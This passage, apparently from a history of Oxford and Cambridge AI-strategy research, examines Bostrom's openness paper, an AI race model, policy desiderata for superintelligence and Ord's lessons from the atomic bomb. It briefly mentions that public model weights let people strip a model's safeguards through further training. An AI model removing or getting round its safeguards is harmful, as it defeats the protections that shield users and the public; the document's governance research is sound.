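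In the same month ten members of MIRI flew from California to Oxford for a week-long workshop on the control problem. Much of it was technical, but the participants also discussed the principles of AI policy, geopolitical strategy and the importance of AI compared with other existential risks. They considered whether countries might build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a person) together, as they had built the International Space Station. A shared project would remove the race between its members but not a race with countries that stayed outside, and the members would have to agree on who controlled the result.

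Kumar's page lists both workshops as the SAIRC's and mentions neither partner, though they were not internal meetings. CSER was the only partner with a formal part in the grant, but FHI also discussed strategy with MIRI, and did at least as much with MIRI that year as with CSER. After the Oxford workshop, FHI and MIRI ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which drew over fifty people from 25 institutions.

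FHI and CSER also met at other times. Leike and the FHI researcher Eric Drexler visited Cambridge to talk about AI. The two institutes held a workshop on future developments in biological engineering, and Drexler helped lead a workshop, hosted by CSER, on making materials and devices atom by atom. The institutes evidently worked together easily, as they had since 2013, but much of their joint work had little to do with AI strategy.

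### The Leverhulme Centre

CSER's main contribution to AI research in this period was to help create CFI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, awarded the University of Cambridge £10 million in December 2015 for a centre that would last ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had developed the proposal at CSER, and CSER described CFI in its summer update as a "major side project" that it had spun off. Price became director, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering, as his deputy. Cambridge led the centre as its hub, with three spokes run by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

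CFI planned to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities, most of them starting in April 2017. Its research would be broader than the SAIRC's. It would focus on the long-term safety of AI, but also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about different kinds of intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of its most important effects would be on careers, because talented people could now expect to stay in the field. A three-year grant, renewable one year at a time, could hardly offer them that. CFI had about three times as much money a year as the SAIRC, for more than three times as long.

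Kumar lists eight ongoing SAIRC projects, and the only entry that mentions Cambridge is the one on setting up CFI. Kumar explains that CFI would "greatly leverage the work of SAIRC over the coming decade" by bringing in academics and partners with new expertise. This is a reasonable account of how the two centres were related, since the SAIRC's grant would end in 2018 and CFI could employ people to carry on the work. The entry may also have been meant to help renew the grant, because yearly renewal depended on such reports and CFI was by far the largest thing that the Cambridge partner could report.

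It is much harder to credit FLI's grant with creating CFI. The Leverhulme Trust announced its award only three months after the SAIRC's grant period began, and the four universities almost certainly needed longer than that to prepare a proposal on this scale. Ó hÉigeartaigh described Musk's programme as separate, though he also wrote that it had "helped massively boost this field". Winning FLI's largest award in July may have made the Cambridge team look more credible to the trust, but nobody can say how much without the trust's own account of its decision.

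### How even the partnership was

Oxford had the larger role in the SAIRC in its first year. It held the grant, advertised all three fellowships and hosted both workshops. FHI researchers wrote the three papers on Kumar's list, one of them with a co-author at DeepMind, and worked on seven of the eight ongoing projects. The list probably exaggerates the difference, because FHI most likely drew it up. Cambridge may also have had a fair share of the money and been slow to spend it. Still, the SAIRC seems to have been an FHI programme in which CSER took part, which is not very surprising, since FHI was much larger when the two applied.

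The division looks more even when both grants are counted. FHI won part of the Leverhulme money through CFI's Oxford spoke, and Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that it would let the institute "significantly further scale up" its research. Each university therefore led one large AI project and had a smaller part in the other's. It is uncertain whether anyone planned this, but it gave Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues a good reason to put their effort into CFI while FHI built up the SAIRC. The two sides worked together more closely from the end of 2016, when they began preparing their joint February 2017 workshop on the misuse of AI.

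## Research on openness and races between AI developers

In December 2015, three months into the SAIRC's grant period, Elon Musk and several partners founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that intended to share its research. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could hold overwhelming power. Bostrom, whose centre also depended on Musk's money, was less sure. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he asked whether the world would be better off if developers shared more, and concluded that the answer depends on what they share and when.

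Bostrom finished the paper in April 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published it the next year. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described it as the first thorough study of openness in AI with existential risk in mind. It was the only finished strategy paper among the three that Kumar listed for the SAIRC. But FLI's money probably did not pay for it. The 2016 version names no funder, and an August 2019 correction to the journal version credits the European Research Council, presumably through the UnPrEDICT programme. The paper's clearest link to the SAIRC is that Bostrom signed it as the centre's director.

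### What developers can share

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean that a developer promptly releases all its source code and publishes its algorithms and scientific ideas. He treats openness as a matter of degree. In 2016 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and gave away some of their software, but they did not, for example, put webcams in their laboratories so that rivals could listen in.

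In the short term, sharing code and science spreads existing techniques. If a company publishes a program that recognises faces, others can use it at almost no cost and the company still has its own copy. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much was already public. Over a somewhat longer period, sharing also affects how much new research companies fund. A company has less reason to invest in an invention it cannot keep to itself, so a law that forced everybody to share might slow progress. But researchers would also waste less effort repeating each other's work, and Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He was more confident that progress would speed up if a single laboratory chose to share more than was profitable, especially if it worked on basic theory.

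Companies also have selfish reasons to share. Talented researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a company that forbids publishing will find them harder to hire. A software company can give its program away and charge for technical support.

Bostrom thought faster progress would be good on balance in the near term. He noted that 1.2 million people die on the roads each year and that driverless cars might eventually prevent many of these deaths. He also considered autonomous weapons, surveillance and unemployment, but expected economic growth to outweigh the harm. He admitted that this was mostly an extrapolation from earlier technologies. He made an exception for the code of autonomous weapons, but basic research is hard to sort this way because a hospital or an army can use the same learning algorithm.

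Bostrom's main worry was that, in the long term, sharing code and science could leave developers dangerously close together in the last stage of a race to superintelligence. He thought sharing data was similar, except that developers may have to protect privacy and many data sets are useful for only one application.

He saw much less of a problem with sharing safety techniques, which he called "unambiguously good" as long as developers did not give away much else. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and about who controls a project. Such openness helps projects whose aims many people support, and a company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush. Companies could strengthen this effect by owning shares in each other or starting joint ventures.

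Openness about capabilities, meaning what a developer's systems can do and what it expects them to do soon, is harder to judge. It would help governments and the public prepare. It would also show a government when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on who would otherwise control it. A company that learns its rival is only slightly ahead might take more risks to catch up.

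### How openness could leave no time for safety

Suppose the last part of a laboratory's safety work takes six months and cannot begin until its system is nearly finished. With a year's lead, the laboratory can stop improving the system, do the work and still be first. But if it has published its code and ideas, several rivals may be only a month behind, and it can do the safety work only by giving up its lead, perhaps to someone less careful.

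Safety may also make a system perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals, unlike one with close rivals, could accept this for a while and use the time to find a faster safe design or to arrange an agreement against unsafe ones.

Openness would probably increase the number of rivals too. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without proper safeguards, the chance of at least one being willing would be 19% with two rivals and 88% with twenty. A large group would also find it harder to agree on a pause.

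The argument assumes that important safety work has to wait until the end of the race, since otherwise a laboratory could finish it in advance. It also assumes that the leader is ahead because of its code and ideas. A company with ten times as much computing power as anyone else could publish its code and keep much of its lead. If superintelligence was still decades away in 2016, anything developers published then would have spread by the end of the race anyway, so publishing it would do little harm. A laboratory could therefore start open and close later. But Bostrom noted that this would defeat one of the main purposes of openness, because a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not really promised to share advanced AI.

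### Power, outside help and whose lives count

Bostrom took Musk's worry about concentrated power seriously, and agreed that openness would make it less likely that one developer could keep the benefits of AI for itself. It is less clear who would gain instead. If the main obstacle is computing power, openness favours governments and rich companies, which can buy more computers. If it is one last idea, openness may favour a small group that happens to find that idea.

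He illustrates the second possibility with a deliberately simple model. A project needs a certain number of key ideas, and a larger group is more likely to find each one. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in time, a group of ten has a 65% chance. If the project needs five ideas and everybody works in secret, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, but only 6.5 times as likely if four of the ideas are already public.

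Openness would also make a singleton less likely. Bostrom thought this might be catastrophic, even though a singleton could itself be dangerous. His example is a microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. If many independent groups can make it, one of them will probably release it eventually, on purpose or by accident. A singleton could stop them all, though it might not use its power well. People who fear tyranny more than uncontrolled competition could accept most of Bostrom's analysis and still prefer openness.

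Bostrom doubted that many AI systems of similar ability would keep each other in check, as some people hope. One reason was that openness encourages developers to copy the same design, and systems with the same flaw may fail together.

He was more positive about help from outsiders. Developers can easily fool themselves about safety because they get much less feedback about safety than about performance. A program that plays chess badly loses games, but one that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may pass every test. Outsiders who can examine the system might notice what its makers want to overlook, and may care more about the public than about the product. A habit of sharing could also build trust between developers.

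How much risk to accept in order to get superintelligence sooner depends on whose lives count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and Bostrom thought superintelligence might greatly reduce the death rate. If it ended nearly all deaths, getting it a year sooner would save about 1% of the people now alive. Someone who cares only about people now alive might accept roughly one percentage point of extra risk of human extinction for each year gained. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept far less, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a year's delay would barely affect them.

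Bostrom mentions, only in a note, that people alive now also have a selfish reason to want a close race. Most would rather be sure of a small share of an enormously rich future than gamble on a large one, and a close race makes it more likely that the winners will have to share. This matters because most governments and voters care mainly about people who already exist.

He did not reach an overall verdict. He thought that a closer race would increase existential risk, that outside participation would help, and that openness would change the speed of progress only modestly. He left others to work out the size of these effects.

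### The race model

Bostrom could draw on a model that he had helped to develop before the SAIRC existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

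Armstrong and his co-authors assign a payoff of 1 to the team that builds a working AI and 0 to every team if there is a disaster. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is what they call enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

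Two teams that know each other's capabilities might have an enmity of 0.5, with a capability of 1.4 for Team A and 1.2 for Team B. If A chose complete safety, its score would be 0.4, and B could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5, so B would race. A therefore has to lower its safety level until B no longer wants to race.

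This happens when A's safety level falls to 0.4. A's score is then 1.0, and B could beat it only by cutting its own safety level below 0.2. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So B lets A win, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

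This formula illustrates Bostrom's argument about openness. If A shares its code and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But if sharing also builds enough trust to halve the enmity, the safety level returns to 0.4. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity. The case against openness therefore holds only if sharing narrows the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity, and neither paper includes measurements of this.

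The general formulas cover three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
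| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, though extra teams can sometimes make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions. Teams that don't know where they stand have neither reason to be less careful. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from true information. But more knowledge sometimes reduces the danger. With a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 56% chance of disaster, compared with 42% if they know both.

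The maximum capability represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A higher maximum makes the race safer, whatever the teams know. The model does not include code sharing, but if sharing makes the teams more alike, it should have the same effect as a lower maximum and increase the danger in all three cases.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions that only the first AI matters, that precautions always slow a team down, that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that teams cannot make binding agreements, so they are not forecasts. Some safety work also improves a product, and a company would do that work even in a close race. The model is useful mainly for showing which facts one would need to know, such as how much time a laboratory gains by being careless.

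### Brundage's unfinished simulation

Brundage tried to model openness. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reported that he was turning his game-theoretic model into a computer simulation, and he was still working on it in early 2017. He never finished it, and he explains what went wrong in his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

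Brundage built the simulation with David Kristoffersson, who worked for FHI temporarily. It was agent-based, meaning that the researcher observes what happens when many simulated developers follow simple rules. Each developer had some capabilities it could share, such as algorithms, and others it could not, such as money for hardware or the skill of its staff. Developers shared with everyone, with selected partners or with nobody, and then did more research. At the end, Brundage measured how unequal their capabilities were. He also gave them different preferences, which could stand for how malicious or careful they were, to see what happened if developers shared only with others like themselves.

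The hardest part was deciding how sharing changes each developer's capability. Suppose one developer has a capability of 10, another has 20, and they share everything. Both might end up at 30, but only if their knowledge did not overlap. Under another rule Brundage tried, both end up at the leader's level of 20, so the leader gains nothing and loses its advantage. Under a third, each developer gains part of what the others share. Bostrom's argument depends on which rule is closest to reality, and Brundage found little written discussion of this question.

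Brundage ended up with so many settings that the simulation was no longer elegant or clearly plausible. Capabilities often rose sharply for no good reason, and at times a programming error gave developers back the capabilities they had just shared. The code is public, but he never published the results as a paper, and he draws no conclusion from them about whether openness is good. The attempt was still useful because it exposed a gap in the argument that is easy to miss in prose. It also shows that the SAIRC's promise to test policies was hard to keep, even in a simulation.

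### Would rational developers race?

Toby Ord, the FHI philosopher, raised a different objection to the race model. Kumar lists an early version of a paper in which Ord suggested that rational players might have strong incentives to avoid "races to the precipice". It seems never to have been published, and an online bibliography still lists Ord's *AI races* as unpublished. The abstract there was written by an AI, so the details are a little uncertain. According to the abstract, Ord argued that laboratories are unlikely to end up with very low safety because all of them have better options. For instance, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of their work, such as publishing safety research.

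The race model shows why this is attractive. If two equally capable laboratories with enmity of 0.5 both race at a safety level of 0.2, each has an expected payoff of 0.15. If they toss a coin and the loser drops out, the winner can choose complete safety, and each laboratory's expected payoff before the toss is 0.75. Even at maximum enmity, each can expect 0.5 from the coin toss and only 0.1 from the race.

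After the toss, the loser gets 0.5 if it keeps its word, but it could secretly carry on at a safety level of 0.9, overtake the winner and get 0.9, so somebody has to enforce the deal. It is probably easier to check that a laboratory has stopped than to check how careful it is, which favours Ord's idea. But a government would find it much harder to convince a rival government that it had no secret project.

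Brundage made a similar point in his dissertation. He thought the race model treated AI competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating, whatever the other does. He suggested the competition might instead be a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, and will cooperate if each trusts the other to.

The difference may depend on how much safety a laboratory must sacrifice to get ahead. Suppose that a shortcut guarantees either of the same two laboratories victory over a careful rival. If both are careful, each can expect 0.75. If the shortcut lowers safety only to 0.9, a laboratory that takes it against a careful rival can expect 0.9, and the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it lowers safety to 0.6, the laboratory can expect only 0.6 and does better to be careful, as long as its rival is careful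 too.

Brundage had some reasons for hope. Many countries can use the same software at once, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. Countries will also make many decisions over many years, and can respond if a rival starts to cheat. After he moved to OpenAI, he extended this work to companies. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, gain little from cheating, lose little if others cheat, and would all suffer if everyone cheated. This paper is the clearest published result of the work on races that Brundage began at FHI, although all three authors worked at OpenAI by then.

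The disagreement continues. Katzke and Futerman (2024), whose view is close to Ord's, argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race is so dangerous that states should prefer to cooperate, as long as they can trust each other. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) gives a less hopeful model, in which each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Tighter restrictions make it safer but less useful in the contest. Players may go ahead even if they value winning much less than avoiding destruction. So rationality alone does not prevent a race, and Ord's conclusion depends heavily on whether the players can make agreements and verify that they are kept.

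### The case for open development

Others worried about sharing AI openly before Bostrom did. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines a careful Dr. Good who publishes her designs but holds off running them until she has tested them. A Dr. Amoral downloads the designs and switches on a superintelligence without waiting, so the least careful developer determines when it happens.

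Defenders of openness reply that secrecy has drawbacks too. *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, argues that secret projects escape criticism, so their mistakes last longer and open societies do better in the long run. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* points out that many of his arguments apply well beyond technology. They are strongest where a mistake is visible and people have time to correct it, so they do not answer Alexander's example, in which no one could recover from the first mistake.

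Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more practical case for openness in July 2024, when Meta released a large language model for anyone to download. He argued that open systems are safer because many people can examine them, and that openness stops a few companies from controlling AI. He also argued that secrecy would not keep advanced models from hostile states, since spies can steal a model that fits on a portable drive. This last argument is a real challenge to Bostrom's case against sharing, which assumes that a laboratory can protect its lead through secrecy. However, Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it had less to lose by giving them away. Bostrom had described this kind of motive in 2016.

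Krakovna (2016) wrote *Clopen AI* a few months after Bostrom's paper appeared. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both very bad, and wanted developers to decide separately about each kind of information. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to release than code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a description. A developer could also publish the code that defines what a system is trying to achieve, without the code that makes it good at achieving it, so that the public could judge the goal. This would work well for a system with a written goal, but modern language models learn most of their behaviour from examples, so there is no short piece of code to inspect. The SAIRC's later report on malicious use also gave advice on when researchers should hold back their results.

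### What open-weight models have shown

Bostrom wrote mainly about source code and ideas. Later debate has mostly been about weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model from its weights and train it further, even if the developer keeps the training data and methods secret. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats the release of weights as partial openness in a model of the AI race. This is reasonable for studying competition, but releasing weights differs importantly from other kinds of openness because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can stop publishing its ideas at any time.

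Bostrom correctly warned that a laboratory could start open and close later, so early openness was not a dependable promise to share advanced AI. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. OpenAI published the email in 2024. In 2019 the company at first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, and Brundage was directly involved in that decision. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training data. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. OpenAI became somewhat more open in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models that were weaker than its best.

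Bostrom's point about outside researchers has also held up fairly well. University scientists can study how a model with public weights works and test ways of making it safer, which they cannot do with a model they reach only through a company's website. But the same access lets other people remove a model's safeguards with some extra training. Bostrom hoped that openness would help safety more than performance, and it is hard to tell whether it has, because outsiders also use open models to build better products.

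Secrecy may give a leading AI developer less time for safety work than Bostrom's argument suggests, if rivals are only months behind anyway. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its method secret. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Other developers could then copy DeepSeek's method, as Bostrom would have expected, but DeepSeek had caught up even though OpenAI had not shared its own. A few months could still matter, since Bostrom's example of a safety delay was six months.

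Musk's hope that everyone would have AI powers has come only partly true. Millions of people can download a capable model, but few can afford to train one or to run thousands of copies. This fits Bostrom's prediction that computing power would matter more once algorithms were widely available. Several companies are competing near the front and none has taken the whole market, so the assumption that the first to finish wins everything has not held for the systems built so far.

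Predicting which companies will share is also difficult. Mladenovic and her co-authors prove that, in their model, it is NP-hard in general to determine whether a certain kind of stable outcome exists when each developer must choose to be open or closed. This means no known method can solve every large case quickly. A real company can act without solving the general problem, but the result helps explain why Brundage's simulation became unmanageable.

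Nobody can yet judge Bostrom's central claim, that a close race would stop the leader from pausing when it matters most, and experts still disagree about whether speed itself is the danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greater danger is a long period in which countries may miscalculate because they do not know how close their rivals are. If she is right, faster development could make the world more stable. The race model partly supports both of them. In the model, a close rival makes the leader less careful, but knowing every competitor's exact position makes a race safer in some cases and more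 dangerous in others.

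## Papers on the aims of AI policy and the lessons of the atomic bomb

A model of an AI race can show which policies make a disaster less likely. In December 2016 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to work out what else a good policy should achieve, in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. The paper is more clearly linked to FLI's grant than Bostrom's paper on openness is, because its later version acknowledges funding from both FLI and the European Research Council.

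### Aims that rival ideologies could share

Bostrom and his co-authors use "desideratum", which ordinarily means a desirable quality, for a consideration that deserves more weight in long-term AI policy than in other kinds of policy. AI safety is one example. A law requiring tests before release is a policy that might serve it, though they did not propose one. In September 2016 Kumar described the planned paper as covering both desiderata and "potential paths to achieving these", but the finished version left concrete policies for later work.

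The paper stopped there because people disagree about values, and a proposal built on one ideology would mainly persuade those who already hold it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to get round this by asking how superintelligence should change a person's political priorities, whatever those priorities are today, as they explain in the later version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020).

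They write *X* for the weight that someone now gives to an aim, such as economic equality, and *Y* for the unusual circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The weight that the person should give the aim in those circumstances is *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). In the simplest case, *f* adds a fixed amount. If it adds 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, a libertarian might move from 1 to 3 and a socialist from 7 to 9. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. A map of political opinions with an arrow at each point to show this movement would be what mathematicians call a vector field.

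The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern, because *f* would be just a lookup table if every ideology needed different advice. Bostrom and his co-authors also leave out advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, superintelligence might give each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, but more attacks by both would not count as a desideratum.

They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and can replace almost all human labour, including research. Readers who doubt this can treat the paper as a thought experiment.

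### The size of the benefits and who gets them

The desiderata come in four groups. The efficiency group covers making the benefits of AI as large as possible and not losing them. Superintelligence could make the world enormously richer and perhaps let people live far longer, so wasting the opportunity would be unusually bad, and people who hope to benefit themselves would want superintelligence fairly soon. It could also kill everyone, so safety matters more than usual. A third desideratum is avoiding turbulence, since countries often need years or decades to agree on a treaty, and AI might change too much in that time.

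The most controversial aim in this group is "conditional stabilization". It addresses dangers such as a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity, like the microbe in Bostrom's paper on openness. If nothing milder would prevent a catastrophe, someone would need the power to intervene, perhaps through worldwide surveillance, strict control of dangerous knowledge or a singleton. A modest version would be a treaty that lets inspectors enter the largest computing centres and stop work on any system that fails a safety test. This would serve safety and stabilization but might slow progress.

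The allocation group is about who gets the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could go badly wrong, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also receive part of the gains.

Such generosity could become very cheap. In 2017 the world economy produced about $81 trillion. Paying all 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would have cost $304 trillion, nearly four times as much. If the economy grew 75-fold, the same payments would take 5% of output. That growth would take over 200 years at the pace of the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines can match human minds.

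In a world that rich, whether the winners gave anything at all would matter more than whether they gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and his co-authors call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They also apply the idea to animals, arguing that a planner needs to care only slightly about animal welfare to act against factory farming once doing so becomes cheap enough.

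The last aim in this group is continuity, which means avoiding sudden changes in who holds wealth and power. AI could move income from workers to the owners of capital, and automated police could keep a regime in power without public support. Nobody knows who will gain from such changes, and most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, so they have reason to want some insurance.

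Flynn and Dafoe later helped write *The Windfall Clause*, which proposes a concrete policy with the kind of early promise that Brundage had worked on with Bostrom. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output.

### Digital minds and faster decisions

The population group is about AI systems or simulated people that might have experiences of their own. Bostrom calls mistreating them "mind crime". Such mistreatment would be easy to overlook, because a digital mind could suffer without a face or voice to show it, and developers might create many such minds by accident while training a system. It may also be hard to tell what counts as mistreatment, since a digital mind could have needs very different from a person's.

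Even well-treated digital minds could cause trouble by multiplying. If one digital person made a copy every day, and each copy did the same, there would be over a billion of them after thirty days. No government could afford child support for them all, and they could outvote everybody else. Bostrom and his co-authors think a democracy would have to deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new people, or let the rich buy influence by paying for copies.

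They suggest requiring anyone who creates a digital mind to first set aside enough money to support it. They also suggest dividing a person's vote equally with any copies they make of themselves, so that a person who made nine copies would have a tenth of a vote, as would each copy. They would apply this rule to human children as well, which would give members of large families less say than other people. It seems unlikely that many voters would accept that.

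The process group is about how people make decisions. Leaders would need enough technical knowledge to judge expert advice, the wisdom to change their minds, and the ability to act quickly. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a useful precedent for quick action because its members can tighten limits on listed chemicals without waiting for every country to ratify the change.

Leaders may also have to rethink familiar principles. Consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but it would mean much less if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that an agreement with such a system might be valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

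### What changed after 2016

The process group changed most between the two versions. According to a reader's comparison in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, the 2016 version called the group "Mode" and gave it a single desideratum, "Responsibility and wisdom". By 2018 it had three: fresh thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; and adaptability. The demand for speed makes the paper more controversial because it favours institutions that can quickly impose a decision on the whole world, or at least slow AI down until they have had time to decide.

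The 2016 version only hinted at the idea of a vector field, which became part of the title in 2018. The opening also changed. The 2016 abstract describes superintelligence as something that "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century", while the later version assumes it. The paper appeared in 2020 as a chapter of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Oxford University Press.

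### Does everyone really move the same way?

The method depends on the same facts leading people with different values to similar conclusions. Another reader doubted that they would in a comment on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, arguing that someone who cares mostly about material consumption and someone who cares mostly about dignity and relationships may draw quite different conclusions.

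The rich have an obvious reason to prefer continuity to a sudden reshuffling of wealth, but the poor might welcome the reshuffling. Bostrom and colleagues admit in a note that the poor would gain on average if everybody drew lots for somebody else's fortune. They also give the best reply, which is that they recommend continuity only to people who dislike concentrated or reshuffled wealth. Drawing lots would leave the gap between rich and poor as wide as before, and most people who want to help the poor would prefer a smaller gap to a different set of rich people. The poor would also have little to gain if AI left everything in the hands of one company or country.

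This is a fair defence of continuity, but it does not help much when two desiderata conflict. Conditional stabilization might require worldwide surveillance, and the same paper warns that automated surveillance could free a regime from needing public support. Limiting such powers to emergencies is reassuring if one trusts whoever declares them, but the system would probably have to exist beforehand. Two people could therefore accept every desideratum and still disagree about whether to build it.

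The list is therefore more useful for checking whether a proposal has neglected something, such as digital minds or people outside the leading countries, than for choosing between policies. It should also remain fairly useful if the technology develops unexpectedly, because, as the reader who compared the two versions noticed, the points about allocation and process would apply to almost any technological revolution. Bostrom and his co-authors did not claim that the list was complete, and they expected concrete proposals to differ between governments and companies.

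### Ord's history of the atomic bomb

Toby Ord looked for guidance on AI in the development of the atomic bomb. He drafted his study in April 2016, and Kumar reported that September that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had accepted it. The Future of Humanity Institute still called it forthcoming in its review of the year, but no *Bulletin* version seems to have appeared. GovAI published the study in November 2022 as *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Ord probably changed little in the meantime, because he gives costs in 2016 dollars and refers to the 2015 Puerto Rico conference as recent.

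The bomb makes a good case study because all five major powers in the war tried to develop one: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Ord drew a diagram of what success required. A country had to understand fission and chain reactions, commit itself politically and build a bomb from uranium-235 or plutonium. Making plutonium required a reactor, which could use graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

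The diagram shows how a small mistake could close off a whole route. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and never checked the result, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Americans made a similar mistake with centrifuges for separating uranium. They gave up on a design that did not work, but small teams later built centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods. Ord advises rechecking basic assumptions and, if money allows, trying several routes at once.

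### Cost and speed

The United States took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and wasted a good part of that time. The government did nothing for about half a year and gave only minor support for the next three years. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, but the head of the American programme filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed for a much larger effort. The United States spent over 100 times as much in the last three years as in the three before. If governments treated AI the same way, their past spending would be a very poor guide to how fast they could move.

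The American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, which was roughly what the country spent on the war in nine days. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost, and most of the money went on building and running huge factories.

Experts predicted the bomb's explosive power much more accurately than its cost. The British committee estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost over 40 times as much and could make about six. The committee underestimated the explosive power by a factor of only about four, partly because the actual bomb contained much more uranium than expected.

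Ord was also impressed that the two very different types of bomb were ready within three days of each other, which he attributed partly to accurate planning. He probably makes too much of this, because the three days are the gap between the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Americans had already tested a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in energy per kilogram, since plutonium releases about three million times as much as TNT, but the early bombs were probably no cheaper than the same explosive power in TNT. An AI system could likewise be far more capable than its predecessors and still cost too much to replace many workers.

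### Secrets that leaked

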